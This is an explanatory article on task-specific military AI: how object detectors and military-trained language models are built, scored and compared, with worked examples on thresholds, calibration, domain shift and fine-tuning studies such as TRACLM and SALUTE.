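# Task-specific military AI and the people who operate it

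## What task-specific military AI is

Task-specific military AI is software that armed forces use for one defined job, such as finding vehicles in aerial video, recognising ships in radar images or forecasting when an aircraft part will fail. Most current examples are models, which are programs trained on examples rather than given rules written by a programmer. Armed forces also use general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose developers train them on broad data for many uses. Most task-specific systems give information or advice to a person, and some guide weapons.

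Suppose a drone films a road. A detector runs on the video and draws a box around each thing it classes as a vehicle, with a label and a score between 0 and 1. It can only use labels from a fixed list, so its makers can count its errors against video in which people have already marked every vehicle. A staff officer could instead give the video to a chatbot and ask what is happening on the road. The chatbot writes a paragraph, which may mention a convoy and suggest that it is resupplying a unit, and can turn this into a draft report if asked. Because its answers aren't limited to a fixed list, the chatbot is far more useful for some purposes, but its output is much harder to score. The officer also can't tell from the wording alone whether a truck it describes is really there.

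### Narrow tasks and military data

Military AI systems differ in how narrow their job is and in whether their training material is military. These two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations, but discussions often conflate them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes three of the systems in the table below. The fourth, a chatbot that a US start-up advertised to military users, comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025).

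| | Civilian or general training material | Military training material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One defined job** | Clearview AI's face recognition | Target recogniser in the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile |
| **Many jobs** | Language models on Ask Sage, a platform for US government staff | Chatbot trained on material that reportedly includes military doctrine and the law of war |

Clearview AI says it has compiled 10 billion pictures of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. The pictures are not military, but the company offered its facial recognition system to Ukraine, where Wood and colleagues think the likely uses include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints. A ship detector is a task-specific model and belongs in the top row. Its column depends on whether its training images came from civilian satellites or from a navy's own sensors. A language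 model that its developers trained further on doctrine is a domain-specific model. It was trained on more military text than most language models, but it still summarises, answers questions and drafts, so it belongs in the bottom row.

The distinction matters because the two properties address different concerns, and a system can have one without the other. A narrow task makes a system easier to test. Military training material makes it more likely that the system's training covered the conditions it will face, such as camouflage or an unfamiliar reporting format.

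### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A detector's function takes in the brightness of each pixel and gives out boxes and scores. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary and so are the boxes. Training then runs through examples for which the right answer is already known. Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for the correct boxes, $\theta$ for the parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's current output. A loss function $L$ measures how far the output is from the right answer, and each step shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

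$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After very many steps the boxes land on vehicles, although nobody has written a description of a truck into the program. Language models start with the same procedure, except that the input is text and the right answer is the next fragment of it, so people don't have to label anything by hand.

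In fine-tuning, developers continue training an already trained model on a smaller collection of examples of the work they want it to do. A vision model first trained on ordinary photographs already responds to edges, wheels and shadows, so it may need comparatively few aerial images to become a usable vehicle detector. Fine-tuning makes the desired kind of output more probable, but it does not give the model a set of rules or verified facts that it must consult. It can also move a system from one row of the table to the other, because a developer can customise a general-purpose model so tightly that it does a single job. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that general-purpose models lend themselves to customising for military work.

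The manufacturer of the Cheongeom missile cites more than 800,000 frames of target images as training material. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals about 3.7 hours of film at 60 frames a second, or about 9.25 hours at the cinema rate of 24. They reasonably ask whether less than ten hours of footage is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the occupants of the vehicles it hits. But running time is a poor measure of training material. As they acknowledge, the developers probably chose still frames with care, and 800,000 stills from many places, seasons and angles would be far more varied than ten hours of continuous film. A buyer would need to know how varied the images are, which can't be determined from the frame count.

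### From written rules to learned models

A decision support system is software that processes information and offers findings or recommendations to a person who decides. Blanchard and Bruun list three things such software can do: describe, such as by flagging a relevant report; predict, such as where enemy troops will move; and recommend, such as by nominating a target or proposing a course of action (one complete option for carrying out a mission). A system may do only one of these, and it need not contain a trained model. Armed forces have had decision support systems since the 1970s, and the early ones ran on decision trees and rules that people wrote by hand.

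*Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) describes an example from that decade, the sonar program HASP, and its successor SIAP. Stanford scientists and a contractor worked on them between 1972 and 1980 with support from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Underwater microphones picked up the noise of ships' engines, shafts and propellers, and the program had to work out which vessels were present, often with several on one channel. It used IF-THEN rules to group line segments on a plot of frequency against time into whole lines, and those lines into sets of harmonics, which it then traced to a source such as a propeller and finally to a class of vessel. One rule was, roughly, that if a new segment matches an earlier line whose source fell silent less than 30 minutes ago, it is the same source coming back, with a confidence of 0.5. The builders got their rules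 by questioning experts, chiefly a recently retired officer.

MITRE, an American research corporation, tested the program against two expert sonar analysts between December 1976 and March 1978. On a restricted scene drawn from real ocean data, its results were comparable to an expert's. When it had to combine data from several microphone arrays, it did as well as one analyst and better than the other. In a third test, it reported significantly more contacts than the humans did because the signal-processing stage was wrongly splitting broad lines into several narrow ones. The tests involved only two analysts, and the published account comes from the program's builders. Still, this task-specific military system performed at about expert level on its test scenes nearly fifty years ago, without any training in the modern sense.

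To fix the surplus contacts, the builders found the stage that had gone wrong and added rules there, which removed nearly all of the problem. The developers of a trained detector usually can't do that, because no single line of code corresponds to the mistake. Instead, they collect more examples, retrain the detector, and check that nothing else has become worse. But it picks up patterns no expert could put into words, such as how a half-hidden truck looks from above.

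Military AI took decades to move from rules to machine learning. The Belfer Center traces this shift from DART, a US tool from the late 1980s that planned the transport of people and supplies, to Project Maven, which from 2017 used neural networks to recognise objects in surveillance data. Also in 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Until then, developers had generally built a new model for each task. Now they could train one model broadly and adapt it afterwards, which created the choice between a specialised and a general model.

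### Where each kind of system enters a decision

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described decisions in combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. In the road video example, observing means collecting the video and using the detector to find vehicles in it. Orienting means working out the significance of the vehicles using maps, radio intercepts and the previous day's reports. Software that merges data sources can help with this, as can language models that summarise text. A system from the company Primer does some of both steps. Primer says it isolates Russian speech in intercepted audio, translates it and reduces it to a few bullet points. In the decide step, planning software can generate courses of action and rank them for the commander. Wood and colleagues place decision support systems in these first three steps and leave acting to people or weapons.

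Once someone has switched on an autonomous weapon, it senses, recognises, selects and fires, so it runs the entire loop for a particular target. People still decide, but earlier and in general terms, by setting the types of target that the weapon may attack. Blanchard and Bruun use this difference to distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support systems, where a person interprets the output and makes the decision about the particular target.

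The same detector could be used in a decision support system, where the box it draws appears on an analyst's screen, or in an autonomous weapon, where its output feeds a guidance system. The two uses differ in how an error could lead to a death. ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) gives the example of a system for finding temporary command centres that mistakes a peaceful gathering for enemy activity because its training data did not reflect local religious practice. In an autonomous weapon this mistake leads directly to an attack, while in a decision support system someone has to believe it first. Whether people reliably catch such mistakes has to be tested in experiments.

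Governments define autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets, not by the technology inside. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use the US Defense Department's 2023 definition as their standard example. It says that, once activated, such a weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A weapon still counts if its operator can override it, and so do some weapons that contain no AI, including landmines. A remotely piloted drone does not count if its operator makes the decisions about targets and force, no matter how much AI improves the image the operator sees. The wording is disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update. A UN expert group has agreed on a definition for lethal systems only, which covers those that can engage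 a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this is still too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

Some equipment can fall on either side of the line, depending on its settings. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Engineers grade intermediate arrangements on scales with more levels. The line may also be moving. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine describing future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike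 targets. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current systems.

### Which criticisms carry over

If "military AI" covers a sonar classifier, a chatbot and a missile, it is unclear what a criticism of military AI refers to. Wood and colleagues made this complaint in a February 2026 draft. A criticism usually points to a failure, which arises from how a particular system works and matters because of what people use the system for. The word "AI" specifies neither, so an objection that holds for one system has to be argued separately for the next.

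The risks differ across the systems that Wood and colleagues discuss. Face recognition may misidentify people, and may do so more often for some groups than for others. Primer's system processes audio, so it doesn't have this problem, but it might flag an innocent speaker for using a harmless local idiom. Software that predicts when aircraft need maintenance has too little training data on the worst failures, which matter most, because they often destroy the aircraft along with its data. GAMECHANGER, a tool that US defence staff use to search policy documents, mostly retrieves existing text instead of composing new text, so it is less prone to fabrication than chatbots are. Wood and colleagues propose a template in which anyone writing policy about "AI" should state how the system is designed, what it can do, at which step of the work people use it, and who controls it.

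The published article of May 2026 makes a milder claim than the draft. The draft said that "at no point" should anyone discuss or regulate AI as such. The article says "in general" instead, and concedes that a treaty or statute may need an umbrella term to define its scope. That concession seems right, and shared weaknesses are another reason for it. Blanchard and Bruun list several that autonomous weapons containing AI have in common with AI-based decision support: opaque workings, dependence on good data, vulnerability to deliberate deception, and a tendency to fail in conditions they weren't designed for. These criticisms apply across uses, at least for learned models, though how much harm results still depends on the use.

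A more practical limit on the argument is that many fielded platforms combine several kinds of system. MetaConstellation, a product of the US software company Palantir, includes vision models that track objects, language software that reads text feeds, alerts triggered by rules the user sets, and a chat window where the user can ask questions in plain English. This description comes largely from the company. The platform is open to the criticisms of each component and to others that arise only when the components are combined. If the vision model misses a vehicle, a chatbot that relies on its detections will leave the vehicle out too, and the officer reading the answer has no video on screen in which to notice the omission.

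## Models that find and identify objects in sensor data

Published error counts for detectors are useful to readers who know what each number measures, but "accuracy" often refers to several different measurements.

### From labelled images to an alert

To build a detector, annotators first draw a box around every object of interest in each training image and assign each object a class from a fixed list, such as tank, truck or launcher. According to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, the training set for that US programme included at least 4 million labelled images of warships and other military objects. Research datasets are usually far smaller. *SkySeaLand* (2026) provides 1,307 satellite images with 19,101 boxes in four classes, along with a detector that has only 1.22 million parameters and fits in a 4.9-megabyte file. A model that small suits edge deployment, which means running on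 a local device, such as a drone, without a link to a data centre.

Radar data needs a different kind of labelling because few people can recognise a vehicle from its radar echo. Researchers often park known vehicles and record the returns, which is how MSTAR, the standard public collection, was made. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses 3,112 of MSTAR's labelled returns for training and 2,778 for testing, across 11 types of target. Each return shows a single target, so the model only has to name it. A detector must also find the target, so its loss function has two parts, one for wrong classes and one for badly placed boxes.

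Once training is over, a new image goes through several steps:

1. Software cuts a large image into overlapping tiles, since shrinking a whole satellite picture would reduce a truck to a dot. *GeoScope* (2026), a study of very large overhead images, ran its detectors on tiles 400 pixels wide, enlarged to 800.
2. The model proposes candidate objects in each tile, each with its box, class and score.
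3. One vehicle often attracts several boxes, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily.
4. The software discards every candidate whose score is below a threshold.
5. The remaining candidates become alerts. On Maven's screen, a yellow outline marks a potential target and a blue one marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone.

The operator never sees the candidates discarded at step 4. If the threshold is 0.30 and a launcher scored 0.29, that patch of the screen looks like empty ground.

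Some systems also don't show the operator the image. *MARTAC USVs Gain Real-Time Machine Vision from SEA.AI* (2026), a company press release in Naval News, describes cameras on uncrewed boats that report each vessel's type, heading and proximity without anyone reviewing the imagery. The makers argue that no remote operator could watch the video in time at such distances, which is plausible. But error rates matter more when nobody can spot a wrong label by looking at the image, and the press release doesn't include any.

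### What a score means

Ordinary training tends to make a model overconfident on new images, so a score of 0.8 often means less than an 80% chance of being right. This happens because training keeps pushing the scores of correct answers towards 1, even after the model classifies its training examples correctly. Detectors also use the scale differently. *GeoScope* found that two of the three detectors it tested counted objects best at a threshold of 0.15, and the third at 0.20. A candidate that scored 0.18 would have counted as an object for the first two but not for the third.

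A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

Engineers check this by running the detector on labelled images that it did not train on, grouping the detections by score, and calculating the share that is right in each group. If detections with scores around 0.85 are right only 60% of the time, the detector is overconfident in that range. The engineers can then fit a correction so that the score on the screen matches how often detections with that score are right. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal values by a single number before they become scores. This leaves the ranking of candidates for a given class unchanged, so calibration does not help the detector find more launchers.

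The correction is valid for conditions like those in the calibration images. If launchers are much rarer in the next valley, a detection with the same score will be correct less often there, even if the terrain looks the same.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. With $TP$ for true alerts, $FP$ for false alerts and $FN$ for missed objects:

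$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

In an invented example, a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. At one threshold, it detects 90% of the launchers (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 other objects (its false-alarm rate). A stricter threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but lowers recall to 70%.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
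| --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers found | 90 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alerts | 99 | about 10 |
| Precision | 48% | 88% |

At the looser threshold, the detector flags only one harmless object in a hundred, but harmless objects are so numerous that more than half of its alerts are wrong. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the same detector would give 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, a precision of 8%.

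Real detectors can have a far greater imbalance between missed objects and false alerts. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested detectors that search for whatever the user types and had not been trained on overhead images. The test images contained 86,558 labelled objects. With one style of prompt, Grounding DINO gave 2,014 true alerts and 160 false ones. Its precision was 93%, but it missed 98% of the objects. OWLv2 correctly found ten times as many objects but gave 47,058 false alerts. The paper reports a 69% "false positive rate" for OWLv2, meaning that 69% of its alerts were false. The false-alarm rate in the launcher example is instead the share of harmless objects that trigger an alert. At the looser threshold in that example, this rate is 1% even though 52% of alerts are false, so a brochure could accurately report either figure.

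Where to put the threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let $p$ be a calibrated probability that the object is a launcher, $C_M$ the cost of missing a launcher and $C_F$ the cost of a false alert. An alert is worth raising when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The threshold should be 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alert, and 0.9 if a false alert is nine times as bad as a miss.

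Engineers can measure how many launchers a detector misses at each threshold, but weighing missed launchers against false alerts requires judging their consequences, which isn't an engineering question. If an alert only prompts an analyst to pull up a second image, a false one wastes a few minutes. If it leads to an attack, a false one may kill the people in a truck. The commander who answers for how the alerts are used should therefore choose the threshold, from options that testers have measured under local conditions. Leaving the factory default in place effectively lets the manufacturer make that choice. Operators should have a say too, because they know when alerts are arriving faster than anyone can check them.

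### Accuracy outside the training conditions

Training favours any cue that reduces errors on the training images, even an irrelevant one. If most of the tanks in those images stand on sand, sand may raise the model's score for "tank", and a tank in snow may score lower. Researchers call such a change in the images a domain shift. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists road networks, city layouts, vehicle types, lighting, resolution and camera angle among the causes in aerial images. Domain shifts also affect infrared cameras, which work at night. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large shifts between and within infrared drone datasets, caused by weather, altitude, time of day and the sensor.

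Most studies measure the drop in detector performance in average precision, or AP. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the predicted box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step gives a precision for each level of recall, and AP is the average precision along that curve. Mean average precision, or mAP, averages AP over classes and often over several required overlaps. An mAP of 57 therefore does not mean that the detector found 57% of the vehicles.

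Much of the recent public evidence on military vehicles comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 mean average precision (mAP) on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on photographs of camouflaged ones. Branches and netting lowered the score most because they break up a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral camouflage, which mainly changes the surface, lowered it by about 11 points.

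They then used image-editing models to paint camouflage onto the training photographs. The better of two editors raised the score on vehicles with real camouflage to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones. Putting crude black bars across the pictures instead raised it to 62.6, so a good part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. But the editors reproduced multi-spectral camouflage poorly, and training on their images lowered the score on real multi-spectral camouflage from 75.4 to 70.9. After the researchers fine-tuned the editor on 14 pairs of images and used more of its output, the score rose to 79.8. The test images were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicles were clearly visible, and the difficulty was mostly in telling similar types apart. The results therefore provide little evidence about camouflage seen from a drone at altitude, where finding the vehicle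 at all may be the hard part.

A second TNO study, with several European defence companies, tested whether training on civilian data is enough. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight families of public detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, but the best reached an average precision of 29.3% at a required overlap of 0.5. For small objects filmed from the air, no model reached 10% on a stricter measure. Fine-tuning on civilian drone footage raised the best aerial result from 18.7% to 27.1% but made ground-level results worse.

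The study concludes that training on military images is still crucial. That is probably right, but the researchers inferred it from the low scores and did not train a detector on such images for comparison. The low scores also reflect some harmless errors. Several boxes failed the overlap test because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which would rarely matter to someone who only needs to know that a tank is there. Fang and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, give more direct evidence that local data helps. Their method of adapting a detector to a new area beat training on the original area alone by 4 to 23% in AP.

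A model's accuracy can vary widely within a single war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a general image-text model, without further training, to classify vehicle images from three public videos from Ukraine. It was right for 81% of the images from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third. The researchers attributed the differences to video quality. The average, 71%, would not reveal how poorly the model did on the second video. Finding out why a model fails is slow, because someone has to look through the wrong answers for a pattern. They tried to automate this by having software group similar images and describe each group, but on military images the descriptions overlapped too much to replace a human check.

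A test set that resembles the training set can hide all of this. The MSTAR split described above uses a single vehicle, identified by its serial number, for each type of target, and the same vehicle appears in training and testing. The radar looked down on it at 17 degrees for training and at 15 degrees for the test. A high score shows that the model can recognise that particular T-72 from nearly the same angle, but not how well it would recognise another T-72 with different equipment strapped to the hull. *SULAND v2* (2026) similarly reports that few studies test detectors for surface landmines on unfamiliar soil, light or terrain, so published scores don't show which detectors would work in those conditions.

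Decoys are a harder problem than weather because an enemy can design them to fool the detector. If the enemy in the launcher example adds 100 inflatable launchers that set off alerts exactly as often as real ones, the looser threshold produces 90 true alerts and 189 false ones, and precision falls from 48% to 32%. At the stricter threshold, it falls from 88% to 47%. No threshold can raise precision above 50%, because any setting flags as many decoys as real launchers. Only other information, such as heat, movement or data from a second sensor, can separate them.

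### Two accuracy figures from the field

The best-known comparison of a military detector with people concerns early versions of Maven. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's figure could fall to 30% on a snowy day. Its training data leaned towards deserts, so this looks like a clear case of domain shift. Detectors have improved since then, so the figures are no longer a good estimate of what the system can do. They were hard to interpret even at the time. If "60% of the time" means that Maven found 60% of the tanks present, the figure is its recall, which doesn't measure how often it mistook something else for a tank.

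The Indian Army's accuracy figure for Operation Sindoor, its campaign against Pakistan in May 2025, is even harder to interpret. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the operation, gave it to reporters that October. ThePrint reported that the army reached 94% accuracy by feeding an AI system 26 years of historical data and combining this with live feeds. Financial Express quoted Sahni as saying this let the army pinpoint where a gun or missile unit "would be located" on the border, which sounds like a forecast of positions. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* describes the system more broadly, as more than 94% accurate "in locating and enabling targeting".

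Accuracy in the textbook sense is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions not to raise an alert. In the original launcher example, the looser threshold gives an accuracy of 98.9%, and a program that never raises an alert does slightly better, at 99%. A detector that found every launcher but raised 600 false alerts would be 94% accurate, with a precision of 14%. But the general may have meant that 94% of the predicted positions were right, or that the army located 94% of the Pakistani units, either of which would be far more impressive.

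Interpreting the 94% figure requires knowing what counted as one case, how close a predicted position had to be, and how the army learned where the units really were. If the army checked only the places it struck, units that the system missed never entered the count. It would also help to know how much human analysts corrected before scoring. None of this is public, and a February 2026 report by the Council for Strategic and Defence Research, quoted in Financial Express, says that detailed performance metrics remain classified. The figure may well be accurate for whatever the army measured, but it can't be compared with the AP of a detector or with the figures for Maven.

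### Specialised detectors and general vision-language models

A general vision-language model takes an image and a request in ordinary words, and can reply with the coordinates of a box around the object. It has no fixed list of classes, which is an advantage when a new kind of object appears. In tests on product and equipment photographs, *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) found that GPT-4 and Gemini identified 79 to 82% of items that are common on the web and 30 to 32% of rare specialist equipment. A conventional detector scored 0% on classes outside its list. But a general model usually gives its boxes without a score, so a commander can't set a threshold for which detections to accept.

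On everyday photographs, the best general models have overtaken specialist models. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six general models with specialist ones in September 2026. It measured detection in crowded scenes by F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1, compared with 78.4 for the specialist model. Qwen 3.8-Max also beat the specialist, while the other four general models scored between 31 and 70.

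The order reversed for overhead images. When the task was to outline a described object, the specialist's outlines overlapped the true ones by 75.5% on average and Astra's by 26.4%, and the other five did worse. The general models did well on questions that require reasoning about such images. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 50% correctly, against 43.9% for the reference model, which was an earlier general model and not a specialist. So a general model may describe an airfield sensibly but still outline the wrong area when asked to locate an object in it.

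Results on military images show the same gap. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several researchers from China's National University of Defense Technology, tested 43 vision-language models on 10,738 overhead images of launch sites, ports, airfields and similar places. The best model classified the type of scene correctly 88% of the time, and the best at counting objects got 64% right. The models did much worse at locating a described object. GPT-5.4 scored 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26%, and many others scored close to zero.

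The scores of zero are somewhat suspect. Qwen3-VL-8B scored exactly 0 here, but in *OmniEarth* (2026), another test on overhead imagery, having the image raised its score by 63.3 points on the same kind of task. Some models may have scored zero because they gave coordinates in a format that the scoring did not account for. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the descriptions of the objects that the models had to find. Even so, it scored only 50%, which suggests that the models really are weak at this task.

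Specialised detectors outperform general models because they have trained on the right images, and they can lose that lead without such training. *GeoScope* had a general model count objects by dividing a large image into smaller and smaller parts, and compared it with three detectors that had not trained on the image collections used. The general model's median error was 17% on one collection and 42% on another, compared with 25% and 70% for the best detector. Tuning the detectors' thresholds separately for each collection did not close the gap. The comparison covers only counting, which doesn't require a precise box around each object, and it leaves out models built specifically to count. But an armed force that buys a detector trained on someone else's images may have a similar problem.

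None of these studies compares a detector trained on military overhead images with the newest general models on the same military images, the comparison a buyer would most want. The two kinds of model can still be used together. Rasheed and colleagues report that a general model locates objects in overhead images substantially better when it interprets the request and hands the search to a dedicated model, which supplies the bounding boxes.

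## Language models trained on military material

Language models trained further on military text should handle military terms better than models that learned mostly from the web. General models can get these terms badly wrong. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) asked Zephyr, a general chatbot, about getting Class III and Class V supplies to an advancing brigade. In the US Army, these classes are fuel and ammunition, but Zephyr explained them as consumables and repair parts.

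### The US Army's early models

Ruiz and Sell work at the Army's Research and Analysis Center. During an experiment in October 2022, the center's analysts used a small open model to summarise documents on classified networks, and the model handled Army jargon poorly. The center then built its own family of models, TRACLM, in three versions.

For the first version, the center continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,300 unclassified Army documents, which contained more than 80 million tokens (fragments of text, each about three quarters of an English word). The resulting model could continue a text but couldn't reliably follow instructions. The second version started from the larger Llama-2-7B and added 52,000 general question-answer pairs to the training. It behaved like a chatbot but did poorly on follow-up questions. For the third, the center used a larger open model to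 rewrite the Army documents as about 500,000 question-answer pairs, then trained Mistral-7B on these and about 300,000 general pairs.

To measure progress, the center assembled MilBench, a set of five Army tests. Four use sentence exercises, such as choosing a missing word. The fifth has 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point and Army staff college courses. The three versions of TRACLM scored 31.5%, 57.7% and 69.9% on those questions.

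That rise overstates the effect of the Army text, because each version also started from a better model. Mistral's own general chatbot, built from the same base model as the third version, scored 60.8%, so the Army training added about 9 points. Llama-3-8B, a general model with no Army training, scored 72.9%. Its lead over TRACLM is 17 questions and could be chance, and TRACLM did better on three of the four sentence exercises. Still, by the time the center published, a free general model could match TRACLM on the exam without Army training.

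### Three stages of training

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of how such a model is made and what each step contributes. The researchers work at two South Korean universities and at Hanwha Systems, a defence company that supplied 96% of the funding. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it in three stages.

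The first stage, further pretraining, continues the procedure that produced the base model, but on military text. The model predicts each token $w_t$ from the tokens before it, and the loss is high when it gave the actual token a low probability:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The researchers collected 8,119 public documents from the US armed services and the Pentagon, and removed passages that were nearly identical. They had a language model score 15,000 of the remaining passages for military usefulness and text quality, then trained a smaller model to predict those scores and used it to rate the entire collection. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15% left about 107 million tokens. A model trained after dropping 30% performed worse than one trained with nothing dropped, probably because the filter was removing useful material.

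Instruction training, the second stage, teaches the model to answer questions. Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family, generated 255,000 question-and-answer pairs from passages of doctrine and ten years of official defence news. According to one answer, "dynamic target" is an incorrect term because dynamic targeting is a process, and doctrine classifies targets as scheduled, on-call, unscheduled or unanticipated. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that developers usually count the loss only on the answer's tokens.

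In preference training, the third stage, the model sees two answers to the same question and learns to favour the better one. The researchers took about 19,000 of their existing pairs and had Qwen3-30B write a fluent but worse answer to each: incomplete, too general, poorly supported or confused about the facts. They used direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

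Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ the better answer, $y^-$ the worse one, $p_0$ the model before this stage, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, scales the comparison. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the better answer relative to that of the worse one.

All this took about three days on two or three data-centre processors. Further pretraining needed only about two hours of that.

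### What each stage adds

The test, Salute-Bench, has 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open-ended ones, on doctrine and defence news. Another language model grades the open-ended answers from 0 to 100. Park and colleagues trained versions of the model with some stages left out:

| Stages | Multiple choice | Open-ended | General tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 72.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
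| Further pretraining | 78.5 | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| Instruction training | 80.3 | 62.1 | 61.1 |
| Further pretraining and instruction training | 85.1 | 63.5 | 61.7 |
| Instruction and preference training | 84.6 | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| All three (Salute-LLM) | 86.0 | 64.5 | 64.7 |

With the stages applied in order, further pretraining on the manuals adds 6.5 points to the multiple-choice score, instruction training another 6.6, and preference training 0.9. But these gains depend on the order. A model that skipped further pretraining and went through the other two stages still reached 84.6%, only 1.4 points, or 14 questions, below the model that went through all three. The 0.9 points from preference training are nine questions. Differences this small could be chance, although the open-ended scores moved in the same direction. Training on questions about the manuals can apparently teach the model much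 of what it learns from the manuals themselves.

The total gain of 14 points also overstates the effect of the military training. A base model has had little training in answering questions, so some of its wrong answers have nothing to do with military knowledge. Alibaba's own chat version of the same model, Qwen3-8B, scored 77.3% without any of this work. Compared with that score, the gain is about 9 points, similar to TRACLM's.

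It is not entirely clear what produced the 9 points. The researchers kept the passages behind the test questions out of all training, so Salute-LLM cannot have memorised the page with the answer. It must have drawn on other passages about the same material, or on a better general grasp of the vocabulary. It may also have become used to the style of the questions, since Qwen3-30B wrote both the training questions and the test. A test by a different author would distinguish between these explanations.

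### Forgetting and replay

A model stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so each training step on military text can damage other things it has learned. Developers call this forgetting. They usually counter it with replay, which means mixing general material into the military training so that the loss also rises when general abilities decline.

Park and colleagues used replay heavily, mixing 10 million tokens of ordinary web text into further pretraining and 939,000 general examples into the first round of instruction training. When they trained on the military questions alone, the model averaged 56.0 on general tests, compared with 61.7 with replay, and scored 81.6% on the military test, compared with 85.1%. Replay may not account for all of the difference in military scores, because the model with replay also went through the military questions three times and the other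 model only twice.

Most of the preference-training material was general, so the model might now lose military knowledge. Training with only general preference pairs lowered the multiple-choice score from 85.1% to 84.1%. Adding the 19,000 military pairs raised it to 86.0% and left the general average unchanged.

Salute-LLM still follows instructions less well than Alibaba's chat version, a loss that isn't visible in its general average. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a required format or length, Salute-LLM scored 71.0% and Alibaba's chat version 76.3%. Staff work uses many fixed report formats, so that loss could matter more than a few points on doctrine.

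A French-language project reached a similar overall result. Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues (2025), in *O_FT@EvalLLM2025*, adapted Mistral-7B with documents from the French defence ministry and articles from the newspaper *Ouest-France*. Their models improved on defence questions and did about as well as before, or better, on general ones. After further pretraining, their first models never stopped writing, a fault that tables of scores leave out. The cause was a software library that had failed to add the marker that ends each document.

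### Retrieval from documents

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and give it the documents, a method called retrieval. Software splits the manuals into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in wording or meaning and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. If the army revises a manual, someone can replace the file without retraining the model. The system can also show the passage so the user can check the answer against it.

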